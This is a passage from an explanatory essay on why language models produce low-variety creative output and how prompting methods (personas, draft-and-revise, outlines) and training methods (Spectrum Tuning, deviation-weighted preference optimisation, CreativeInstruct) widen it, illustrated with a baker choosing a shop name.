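With a plain request, each of the model's lists was about as varied as a person's, but nearly every session began with much the same product. Ten first ideas scored 4.22 categories, and would have scored three if they were all of the same kind. The older GPT-4o scored 8.71 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.14, which suggests that newer models aren't reliably better at varying their first ideas and may be worse. Each of Gemini's lists was also less varied than a person's (0.90 new categories per idea).

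The gap between models and people is probably smaller than some earlier work implies. Deng and colleagues found that the gap looked two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured with their categories, partly because people word the same idea in many ways. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies of people working with AI and found a small but significant average loss of variety across users. The loss was larger for idea tasks that tightly limited what people could suggest, and a request for bakery names is arguably such a task.

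### Prompts that widen the range

Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) did much of the early work on prompts in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*. They tried 35 strategies with GPT-4 and compared the results with 100 product ideas from business students. In the draft-and-revise strategy, GPT-4 listed 100 short ideas, made them bold and different, and then described them. This raised the estimated number of unique ideas available from about 3,700 to 4,700. The gain matters to a company that wants thousands of ideas, but a baker who wants twenty would hardly notice it. If all the ideas in each pool were equally likely, about 5% of twenty-idea lists would contain a repeat with the smaller pool and 4% with the larger.

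Deng and colleagues' results show a larger benefit within a short list. They attribute this to a model's tendency to elaborate on what it has already written, so that a first idea about a device that tracks progress leads to more such devices. Short titles leave less text to build on, and the instruction to make them different breaks the pattern. People gained nothing from following the same steps, with 83 people producing 184 combinations, compared with 196 from the same number working normally.

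One reason for caution is that the model wrote all ten ideas at once under draft and revise, but one at a time under the plain request. When the researchers repeated the test with ideas written one at a time, draft and revise still reduced repetition, but adding it to personas helped less than before.

Deng and colleagues also tested personas, giving each session an identity picked at random from a public collection, such as "a retired politician who has successfully campaigned for library funding". The starting points spread from 4.22 categories to 13.05, but each list became narrower because the persona stayed the same for all ten ideas. If a model used hidden personas to suggest bakery names, the bakers in a town would get lists that differed more from each other, but each baker would have less variety to choose from. Combining personas with draft and revise fixed this narrowing and beat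 people on every measure in the table.

However, the researchers didn't test whether the ideas were good. If a treadmill accessory invented from the viewpoint of an ink chemist falls into a category with no other ideas, the reason may be that nobody would buy it.

Raising the temperature is easier but has little effect. With GPT-4o, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of combinations from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 the text was often garbled. In *IDEAFix* (2026), specific briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still clustered around digital technology.

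### Two assistants or two personas

A user could also ask two assistants instead of one. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. Participants wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. One group had no assistant, another had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 as a general assistant, and a third had both models at once in different roles. For the creative essay, one model commented on imagination and voice and the other on craft and structure. Of 419 recruits, 247 produced two usable essays.

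The researchers extracted the main points of each essay and measured how similar they were between writers. The average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with the pair. The researchers conclude in their abstract that the pair preserved more variety than the single assistant, which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The gap is only about 0.01, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 6.5% of the time. The pair also added both a second model and separate roles, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

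Essays improved by about a third of a point on a five-point scale with one assistant and a quarter of a point with two. GPT-5.2 was both one of the assistants and the scorer, but its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a sample. More writers felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one. That would be a smaller problem in a brainstorm, where the software could merge two models' suggestions into one list before the user sees them.

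Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, had two copies of GPT-4.1 brainstorm how new technology could improve the training of medical professionals. Each copy contributed fifteen ideas, either as a generalist or as a specialist such as a doctor or virtual-reality engineer. The two worked separately, together, or separately first and then together.

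The researchers clustered the ideas by meaning and measured how well the clusters separated one pair member's ideas from the other's. A score near 0.5 means their ideas were thoroughly mixed. Two generalists scored 0.53 in every arrangement. Working separately, the doctor and the engineer scored 0.74, a dentist and an iOS engineer 0.80, and a doctor and a nurse only 0.50. Different job titles therefore separate the ideas only if the jobs are far apart.

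Giving the pair different jobs didn't broaden their ideas. Straub and colleagues measured breadth by entropy, which is higher when ideas are spread more evenly over more themes. It ranged from 2.33 to 2.62 for the doctor and the engineer, and from 2.73 to 3.18 for the generalists. The comparison is rough because they used eight themes for one pair and ten for the other, with only about thirty ideas in each arrangement. But it fits Deng and colleagues' finding that a persona changes which ideas a list contains and narrows their range. Straub and colleagues also report that the doctor and the engineer had more novel and detailed ideas, but the only graders were copies of GPT-5 in four roles, including doctor and virtual-reality engineer.

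### What each target does to a list of names

For the Overton target, it is again hard to decide what counts as a different kind of idea. Deng and colleagues mention a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which scored as very similar (0.71) on an embedding measure because both have sensors, tracking and an app. A sports shop would stock them as two products, but an investor who has heard many pitches for exercise equipment with an app would probably consider them one idea.

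Whether two bakery names count as different ideas depends on how far the baker has got. At the start, Flour & Salt and Butter & Rye count as the same idea. Once she has settled on two ingredients joined by an ampersand, she only has to choose the ingredients, so the two names count as different. A good first list should therefore offer broadly different kinds of name, and later lists should offer finer variations.

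Steering suits a brief with firm constraints. If the shop sign holds fourteen characters and the baker's partner refuses to work under a pun, any name that breaks either rule is useless. But a model can mistake an example for a constraint. A baker who writes "something like Flour Power" may want a pun, or it may be the only name she has thought of so far. If the model assumes she wants a pun, she gets twenty puns and may never consider anything else. People find it hard to move past an example on their own. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants borrowed from examples even after the researchers had told them not to. The model should obey her constraints strictly, but treat her example as one kind of name among several until she confirms it is the kind she wants.

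Matching a population is useful when the baker wants to know what names other people would come up with. If she plans to let customers suggest names, a distributional model could show her roughly what to expect. Rival bakers have probably considered the most common suggestions, so she could also use those as a list of names to avoid.

A distributional model is a poor way to find rare ideas because it keeps them as rare as they are in the population. If one person in 500 would suggest a particular name, a list of twenty names drawn in proportion to their popularity has about a 4% chance of including it. The model would have to write nearly 350 names for an even chance. Ordinary personas don't solve this problem, and they don't forecast customers' suggestions either. Deng and colleagues showed that the personas' ideas spread about as widely as people's, but did not show that each idea came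 up as often among personas as among people.

### Picking one name from the list

A longer list is worth more only if the user can recognise its best item, and people seem to be bad at this. In an experiment that Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe published in 2006, people working alone produced more ideas, and more original ones, than people working in groups, but the ideas they selected were no better. The selected ideas were also no better than the average of all the ideas. In experiments the same researchers published in 2010, participants tended to choose feasible and desirable ideas over original ones. When told to choose creative ideas, participants made more original choices but were less satisfied with them.

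These participants chose among their own ideas, and it may be easier to judge a model's suggestions without an inventor's pride. Still, a simple calculation shows how much poor judgment could matter. Suppose the quality of names follows a bell curve, and let r be the correlation between the baker's opinion of a name and how well it would really work. If the best of n names is on average Eₙ standard deviations better than a typical name, then the one she picks is on average

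r × Eₙ

standard deviations better.

| Names in the list | r = 1 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.30 | 0.65 |

A baker with fairly good judgment (r = 0.6) does better choosing from five names than a baker with poor judgment (r = 0.3) does choosing from forty. If r is zero, as the 2006 result suggests for some tasks, a list of any length is no more useful than a single suggestion.

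The table also assumes that the names vary in quality independently, but the twenty names at the start of this section came in three kinds. If all the names of one kind were equally good, that list would be worth only as much as three independent names, or 0.85 with perfect judgment instead of 1.87. Real names fall in between, so replacing near-copies with new kinds can help the baker more than doubling the list's length.

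A grandchild choosing a birthday poem may have a high r, because she knows her grandmother. A baker's shop name has to work on strangers, so her own liking for it is weaker evidence. The baker could improve her judgment by reading five names to three customers over the telephone and asking them to spell each one. Letting the model choose seems less promising. *The paradox of creativity in generative AI* reports "limited differential evaluation" for ChatGPT on a problem-solving task, meaning that its creativity ratings differed little between stereotyped and unusual ideas.

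### Two rounds for one bakery

Deng and colleagues advise companies to find distinct directions before developing them. A model can do the same with one user and let her choose the directions. Suppose the baker writes, "Names for a bakery in an old post office. The sign fits 14 characters."

The model drafts about forty short names without showing them, removes those that are too long, and replaces near-copies. It then shows her twelve, each of a different kind:

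> Knead to Know, Second Post, Rye & Salt, Marta's, Ten to Five, Crust, The Hatch, Warm Hands, No Croissants, Bread, Mostly, Heron, 41 Mill Street

("Bread, Mostly" is one name.) She answers, "Second Post and Bread, Mostly. Nothing cuter than that." The second list has ten names:

> Sorting Office, Poste Restante, Parcel, By Return  
> Still Warm, Also Buns, It's Bread, While It Lasts  
> Low Tide, Elbow

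The first line develops the post office theme, and the second develops the dry understatement. The last two names are deliberately unlike both, because she had seen only one example of each kind when she first chose. Suppose she could be happy with four of the twelve kinds, and an example of a kind she likes has a 60% chance of appealing to her. She would then overlook 1.6 of her four kinds on average. Low Tide gives her another chance to consider an unrelated image, a kind she passed over when the example was Heron, and Elbow belongs to a kind she hasn't seen. If she ignores the unlike names again, the model can leave them out of a third list.

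The baker reads 22 names, only two more than in a single list of 20, and writes one extra reply. Eight of the names are variations on something she already likes. She may settle on a direction too early, a risk that the two distant names reduce but don't remove. None of the experiments above had users pick a direction between rounds, so the advantage of this design over one good list of 20 is still a guess.

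The post office also helps make her list different from other bakers' lists, much as a persona would. When a request has no such details, the model could use a different hidden persona for each user's first list, along with draft and revise. It should drop the persona for the second list, because by then the baker's own choices are a better guide.

Some users don't need a second round. Someone who wants twenty tavern names for tonight's role-playing game will probably use most of them, so the model should write all twenty at once.

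## Training a model that can serve all three targets

Hidden premises, personas and two-round lists work around a model's habits without changing them. Those habits come largely from training, so a developer can also try to train different ones. To serve all three targets, a model has to be able to write many kinds of poem, write them in given proportions, and keep to one kind when a user describes or shows her taste, but ordinary post-training makes each of these harder.

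### What an average score does

Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, sets out the usual goal of preference training. For requests x and responses y, the developer looks for the model π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here r(x, y) is a reward, one score meant to reflect human preferences, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best possible π gives each response a probability proportional to

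π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

In the earlier group of users, 50% want a comic rhyme, 30% free verse and 20% a haiku. If the untrained model writes the three kinds equally often, and each kind's reward is the share of people who want it, then with β = 0.1 the trained model writes comic rhymes 84% of the time, free verse 11% and haiku 4%. With β = 0.05, it writes comic rhymes 98% of the time. Averaging the users' preferences is enough to produce this collapse, even though nobody in the example favours familiar text, which the Verbalized Sampling paper proposed as the cause.

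With β = 0.1, three independent drafts would all be comic rhymes about 60% of the time, so a user who wants a range seldom gets one. The proportions also no longer match what people want. Steering suffers because r(x, y) has no term for who is asking. Adding "haiku, please" to the prompt changes x, but the reward can reflect that request only if the training data included similar ones and raters judged them by the stated taste. A user who shows her taste through examples has to overcome the model's strong tendency to write comic rhymes.

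### Raters who see four versions of one answer

The reward comes from raters' choices among a few candidates, which developers usually sample from a model. If 5% of a model's birthday poems are unrhymed poems about a memory, about 19% of sets of four will contain at least one. If the rate drops to 0.5%, only about 2% will. In the other sets, a rater who loves such poems can only pick the best fond, rhyming poem, and that choice counts as a preference for fond rhymes.

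Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured this problem for values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel tips, and chose among four responses to each. One was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with two at opposite ends of a scale and one in between. For most prompts, the scale ran either from traditional to secular values or from security to self-expression.

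People's choices spread widely over both scales in every country. The English answers of 21 language models clustered at the secular, self-expressive end, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis excludes cases where people chose the default reply, so it may overstate the distance between people and models. Even so, the models' candidate responses clearly lacked variety. On average, a set of four independent samples included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" together, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

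They then tested what a model could learn from each sort of candidate. In place of the raters, they used a GPT-4o judge that always picked the response closer to a given value, and they fine-tuned two Llama models on its picks. With independent samples, the tuned models beat the originals about as often as expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When a single model had written the candidates to differ, the tuned models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, this is a fair test of whether the candidates allow learning, but real raters are less consistent than a judge with one fixed value.

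The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first message of each conversation, three of the four candidate responses were negatively correlated and the fourth was Llama's default. The dataset keeps each person's choices separate, with a median of 67 comparisons per person, which helps with steering to an individual. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose among the same candidates, which gives a rough idea of proportions. A group of ten can easily miss rare tastes. If 5% of people prefer a certain kind of response, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten would choose it.

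Community Alignment concerns values, so someone would have to repeat the exercise for poems, with candidates that differ in form, tone and subject. Varied candidates also don't help much if the developer then averages everyone's choices into one score. The data would include the haiku lovers' choices, but the model would still write comic rhymes 84% of the time.

### Many samples from one source

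Spectrum Tuning does not use the score. Sorensen and colleagues built over 90 tasks from more than 40 data sources. Some tasks contain one person's survey answers or ratings, some contain interchangeable texts such as poems in a particular form, and others contain random draws from a known distribution. Each training sequence starts with a description of the source, followed by many outputs from it. Each output may have its own input, such as a survey question.

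For example, the description might be "birthday verses by Tom, aged nine", followed by these outputs:

> Happy birthday Nan. I hope  
> your cake is bigger than the Pope.

> Happy birthday Uncle Keith.  
> Sorry about your missing teeth.

> Happy birthday to our cat.  
> You are eleven. You are fat.

Training starts from a base model and goes through the data once:

1. The software picks a source and shuffles its outputs.
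2. It puts the description first, except in 20% of sequences, where it leaves the description out so that the model also learns to work from examples alone.
3. The model predicts the whole sequence token by token.
4. The software calculates the loss, the penalty for poor predictions, only on the outputs. The model gets no credit for predicting the description or the inputs. If there is no description, the first output doesn't count either, because the model had nothing to go on.
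5. The software adjusts the model to lower the loss and moves on to another source.

When the model predicts Tom's first verse, the only information it has is that a nine-year-old wrote it. It has to spread its probability over everything such a child might write, which teaches coverage. The loss also teaches proportion, because an output to which the model gave probability q has a loss of −log q, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares. If 70% of birthday poems are fond rhymes, 25% are comic and 5% are about a memory, a model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.75. A model with equal shares has a loss of 1.10, and a collapsed model with 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% has a loss of 1.33. A model that gives memory poems zero probability has an infinite loss as soon as one appears, whereas the same omission adds almost nothing to the Jensen–Shannon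 divergence.

The model learns steering from the later outputs in a series. By the time it reaches the cat's verse, a good predictor can infer from the earlier verses that Tom writes couplets with a rude second line. Ordinary instruction tuning has only one reply per request, so it provides no such series.

Sorensen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing which text counted towards the loss. The results are averages over three models. Yield is the number of valid, distinct outputs in 100 samples.

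| Text that counts towards the loss | Divergence from target proportions | Yield from a description | Yield from a description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| First output only | 0.067 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Last output only | 0.103 | 17.1 | 39.6 |
| Everything, including descriptions | 0.075 | 33.0 | 47.1 |

Training on the first output alone can teach coverage and proportion, but the model then makes less use of examples. Training on the last output alone hurts performance most when the model has only a description. The content of the data also matters. After training on 3,900 sequences of ordinary test questions in the same format, the yield from a description was 12.7, compared with 21.8 after training on the same number of Spectrum sequences.

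### What Spectrum Tuning changed

The tests used Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in a base version, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a Spectrum-tuned version. Sorensen and colleagues first compared the base and instruction-tuned versions on steering tasks, such as predicting a person's next answer from her earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33, with one comparison unaccounted for. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, which also included examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So instruction-tuned models can still use examples, but they have trouble when the examples conflict with their usual behavior.

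Instruction tuning can reduce accuracy only slightly but make calibration much worse. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy was 42.1% in the base version and 40.4% in the instruction-tuned version, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Those losses are equivalent to giving a person's real answer a probability of about 22% and 2%, respectively. The instruction-tuned model's predictions were nearly as accurate, but it assigned far too much probability to its wrong answers, which is a serious fault in a model that has to leave room for unusual tastes. The Spectrum-tuned version had an accuracy of 42.6% and a loss of 1.36. Across all the multiple-choice tests, Spectrum Tuning raised accuracy above the base model's in 3 of 15 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so it mostly preserves the base model's steerability rather than improving it.

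The gains in variety are much larger. On 22 tasks whose answers a program can check, Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave 40.5 valid and distinct outputs per 100 samples when given only a description of the task, against 6.2 for the instruction-tuned version. For Llama the figures were 37.4 and 24.0. The base models averaged only 5.8, because over 80% of their outputs were invalid. Over 60% of the Spectrum-tuned models' outputs were valid, against over 70% for the instruction-tuned models, so Spectrum Tuning is better suited to software that draws many samples and filters them than to a user who sees only one. The count can also overstate variety, because any difference in the text makes two outputs distinct. That rule works for names, but it would count two versions of a poem that differed by a comma as two poems.

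To test proportions, the researchers compared the models' answer probabilities with known distributions in seven datasets. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning matched these distributions better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. In the survey of taste in books that Meister and colleagues collected, Gemma's divergence from readers' answers was 0.063 in the base version, 0.328 after instruction tuning and 0.051 after Spectrum Tuning.

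People judged Gemma's replies to two sets of 100 open-ended prompts. On prompts from NoveltyBench, the Spectrum-tuned version had a significantly higher yield than the base and instruction-tuned versions. On prompts from the logs that Jiang and colleagues collected, it did no better than the base model, though both beat the instruction-tuned one. Many of those prompts set a length, such as five words or a couple of paragraphs, and the Spectrum-tuned model often ignored it. That would be a problem for a user who needs, for example, fourteen characters for a shop sign. The annotators judged only whether a reply was valid, so the study can't show whether users would enjoy the extra replies.

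Spectrum-tuned models performed about as well as base models on standard tests of general ability and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best chat reply is fundamentally in tension with coverage, proportion and steering. If so, developers may have to specialise models and either choose one for each use or combine them during text generation.

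### Extra weight for unusual stories

A developer who wants to keep preference training can change how much each comparison counts. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, did this with stories from a Reddit forum, where many people answer the same writing prompt and readers vote. (The same two researchers led the *LiteraryTaste* study.) They define a story's deviation as its average distance from the other stories for its prompt, in meaning, in style or in both. They start from direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model to favour the winner of each pair over the loser, and multiply each pair's loss by the winner's deviation:

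loss = −δ log σ(β log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x))).

Here w is the winning story, l is the losing one, δ is the winner's deviation, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A popular story therefore influences the model more if it is unusual than if it is typical, and training does not reward an unpopular story for being unusual.

The researchers rescale the deviations for each prompt so that the smallest is 0 and they add up to the number of stories. Suppose four stories have deviations of 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.55. If the rescaling is linear, their weights are 0, 0, 0.67 and 3.33, so the model learns nothing from pairs in which either of the two typical stories is the preferred one. That probably explains why quality fell when the researchers used at most four stories per prompt. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed the problem, as did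 choosing better preferred stories. Both fixes reduced variety somewhat, but the stories were still more varied than with the standard method.

On 1,000 new prompts, the best tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote stories that differed in meaning nearly as much as the human stories, and its quality score was close to GPT-4o's. The quality scores came from a model trained on the forum's votes, so they partly measure how well a story suits that forum. In a blind comparison of sets of four stories, Chung and colleagues found that the tuned model's set was more varied than GPT-4o's every time and contained the best story 68% of the time, against 24% for GPT-4o. When they compared the tuned model with Llama 3.1 8B given standard preference training, the figures were 62% to 26% for variety and 50% to 34% for the best story, though the difference for the best story wasn't significant.

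The judges were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries, so their judgments don't cover the prose. Much of the advantage over GPT-4o also seems to come from training on many human answers to each prompt, because the model with standard training was already more varied than GPT-4o. One example suggests that the tuned model may follow prompts less closely. For a prompt about a trembling new king, one of its four stories is about a child who meets spirits while diving, and the summary mentions no king, literal or metaphorical.

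Giving rare stories extra weight helps with coverage but does not directly help with steering. A distributional target needs a different method, because the extra weight intentionally distorts the proportions.

### Switching in mid-sentence

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) aims to combine a base model's variety with an assistant's reliability in one model. To make training data, the researchers have two versions of a model write each text together, using an existing method called BACo. The instruction-tuned version writes the punctuation and any word it gives a fairly high probability, and the base version takes over where many words are possible. The researchers put special markers around the base version's stretches, then fine-tune the instruction-tuned model on 12,000 such texts, three for each of 4,000 writing prompts. The finished model writes the markers itself,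 so it switches in and out of its creative mode several times within a story without the user setting the mode.

The main test used prompts for short narratives. A GPT-5 mini judge estimated how much the stories' plots differed, on a scale where 0 means identical, and rated their relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5.

| Model | Plot difference, standard | Plot difference, CreativeInstruct | Relevance, standard | Relevance, CreativeInstruct |
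|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 | 0.545 | 3.99 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 | 0.523 | 4.26 | 3.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 | 0.483 | 4.91 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.498 | 3.36 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 | 0.478 | 4.76 | 4.01 |

Plots became more varied in all five models, though the gain for Qwen3 32B was tiny. Its developer hasn't released a base version, so the researchers had to train it on texts from an older model. The method also made names less repetitive. The share of unique names among Llama's stories for the same prompt rose from 18% to 37%.

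In every model, relevance fell by 0.34 to 0.75 points and coherence by 0.03 to 0.65, despite the abstract's claim that the method doesn't sacrifice quality. A separate reward model for writing quality did give the new stories higher scores in four cases out of five. The loss of relevance matters most for steering, because a story that strays from its prompt is less likely to match a user's stated taste.

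Three students in technical fields compared sets of five stories from the standard and retrained Llama on 50 prompts. They judged the retrained model's sets more creative 70.3% of the time and more varied 57.4% of the time, though the difference in variety wasn't significant. Sahu and colleagues dropped the students' ratings of quality because agreement was below chance. The results are modest evidence that readers notice an improvement.

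### Variety from an outline

Some methods add variety without training. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) sorts them by what the software adds to each request. In its notation, an output is G(x, z), where x is the request and z is anything extra that changes from one output to the next. At level 0 there is no z, and all the variety comes from random sampling. At level 1, z is something like a random string, which changes the prompt but has no bearing on the content. At level 2, z is a specification, such as a short outline that sets the tone, perspective and main subject.

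They propose two ways to write the outlines. In the first, the model lists a batch of outlines together, each with four to six keywords, and tries to make them as different as possible. In the second, the model lists dimensions and possible values, much as *Luminate* does, and the software picks combinations that differ on as many dimensions as possible.

To measure how much of the variety in z reaches the output Y, they define a transmission score,

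T = I(Y; Z | X) / H(Z | X).

The score divides the part of the output's variety that the sources account for by the amount of variety among the sources. With the small model Qwen3 4B, random strings scored 0.003 and 0.006 on two sets of prompts, and outlines scored between 0.46 and 0.55. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the variety survives, because the estimates are per token and outputs are much longer than outlines, but outlines still scored far higher than random strings.

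An AI judge rated the same model's outputs to everyday requests as much more varied, with scores rising from 2.1 to between 5.6 and 5.8 out of 10. The judge's quality ratings also rose slightly. The gain was smaller on a stricter measure, the number of meaningfully different responses among 20 to a NoveltyBench prompt. That number rose from about 11 with a plain request to 14 with batch outlines, and for GPT-5 mini it rose only from 15.3 to 16.8. Zhang and colleagues also found that outputs from a single outline varied less than outputs from a plain request, so nearly all the gain comes from having several outlines.

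The transmission score is close to a measure of steering, because an outline is an instruction. A model that follows outlines well can therefore serve all three targets. The software gives it outlines of different kinds for an Overton set, draws outlines in the population's proportions for a distributional target, and writes a single outline to match a user's stated taste. So steering is the most valuable of the three abilities to train, at least for tastes that fit into an outline. Serving a taste that a user can only show through examples still requires the kind of steering that instruction tuning tends to weaken.

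The extra step adds little text. Twenty outlines of five keywords each come to 100 words, which is 16% of the length of a single 640-word story but less than 1% of the length of twenty. A user who wants only one story needs perhaps five outlines, from which the software picks one at random.

### Three ways to build the product

A developer who wants a varied mode for creative requests and a standard mode for everything else could train one model with a switch, have a classifier send each request to a suitable model, or offer separate models and let users choose. Nobody seems to have compared the three designs directly, so the table is based on the studies above and some guesswork.

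| Design | Training | Delay | Quality | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a mode switch | One model, with data for both modes | None for the switch itself | Each mode may be weaker than a specialised model | The user leaves the switch in the wrong position |
| A classifier that routes requests | A classifier, plus the models it chooses between | A short step before every reply | Good when the classifier is right | A factual question goes to the varied model, or a poem to the standard one |
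| Separate models | Two models to train, test for safety and run | None, if the user picks one | Each model can specialise | The user doesn't know which model she needs |

A switch can be a simple menu. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes an interface with technical, creative and brainstorm modes, in which the setting that pushes text away from common phrases is 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5 respectively. The brainstorm mode also allows the least fluent wording. The menu gives the user control, but she has to remember to change modes. If she asks for a train time while still in brainstorm mode, she may get an imaginative answer when she needs a factual one.

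A classifier spares her the trouble but makes mistakes of its own. The commercial models that Jain and colleagues tested usually picked the right one of eight categories, and a choice between two modes should be easier. The two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. Let p be the classifier's confidence that a request is creative, g the benefit of the varied model if it is, and h the harm if it isn't. The classifier should choose the varied model only if

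p > h / (g + h).

If a wrong fact is four times as bad as a dull poem, the limit is 80%. Doubtful requests go to the standard model, so some users who ask for a poem get the usual one about a lighthouse.

Some requests belong in both modes. A museum might want a rhyme for a label about the Thames Tunnel:

> They dug beneath the Thames by spade.  
> In 1843 the public paid.

The date has to stay fixed while the wording varies. A classifier that sends the whole request to one model loses either variety or some accuracy. A model that switches in mid-sentence could in theory keep both, but CreativeInstruct was trained on texts in which the base model took over wherever the assistant's predictions were uncertain. A prediction can be uncertain because many words would fit or because the assistant has not learned the year, and the base model took over in both cases.

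Long conversations also make routing difficult. A novelist may ask for a scene, then a fact about tide tables, then a revision of the scene. If a different model answers each time, the prose may change voice between drafts. The classifier could keep the whole conversation on one model, but then the model that is worse at facts would answer the question about tide tables.

Separate models avoid any compromise in training but cost the most to maintain. Running both together on every reply, as BACo requires, doubles the computing cost. A varied model that stays close to a base model also needs its own safety work, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether companies can offer very steerable models without loosening their safety constraints. Separate models make most sense for customers who know what they need, such as a team that simulates readers or generates test data.

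For an ordinary chatbot, one model with an automatic outline step is probably the best starting point. It needs no second model, it keeps the assistant's accuracy, and a mistaken outline for a factual question does less harm than a less accurate model would. It is weakest for users whose taste shows only in examples. The training methods in this section might help those users, but they were tested on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether they would improve the much stronger assistants of late 2026.
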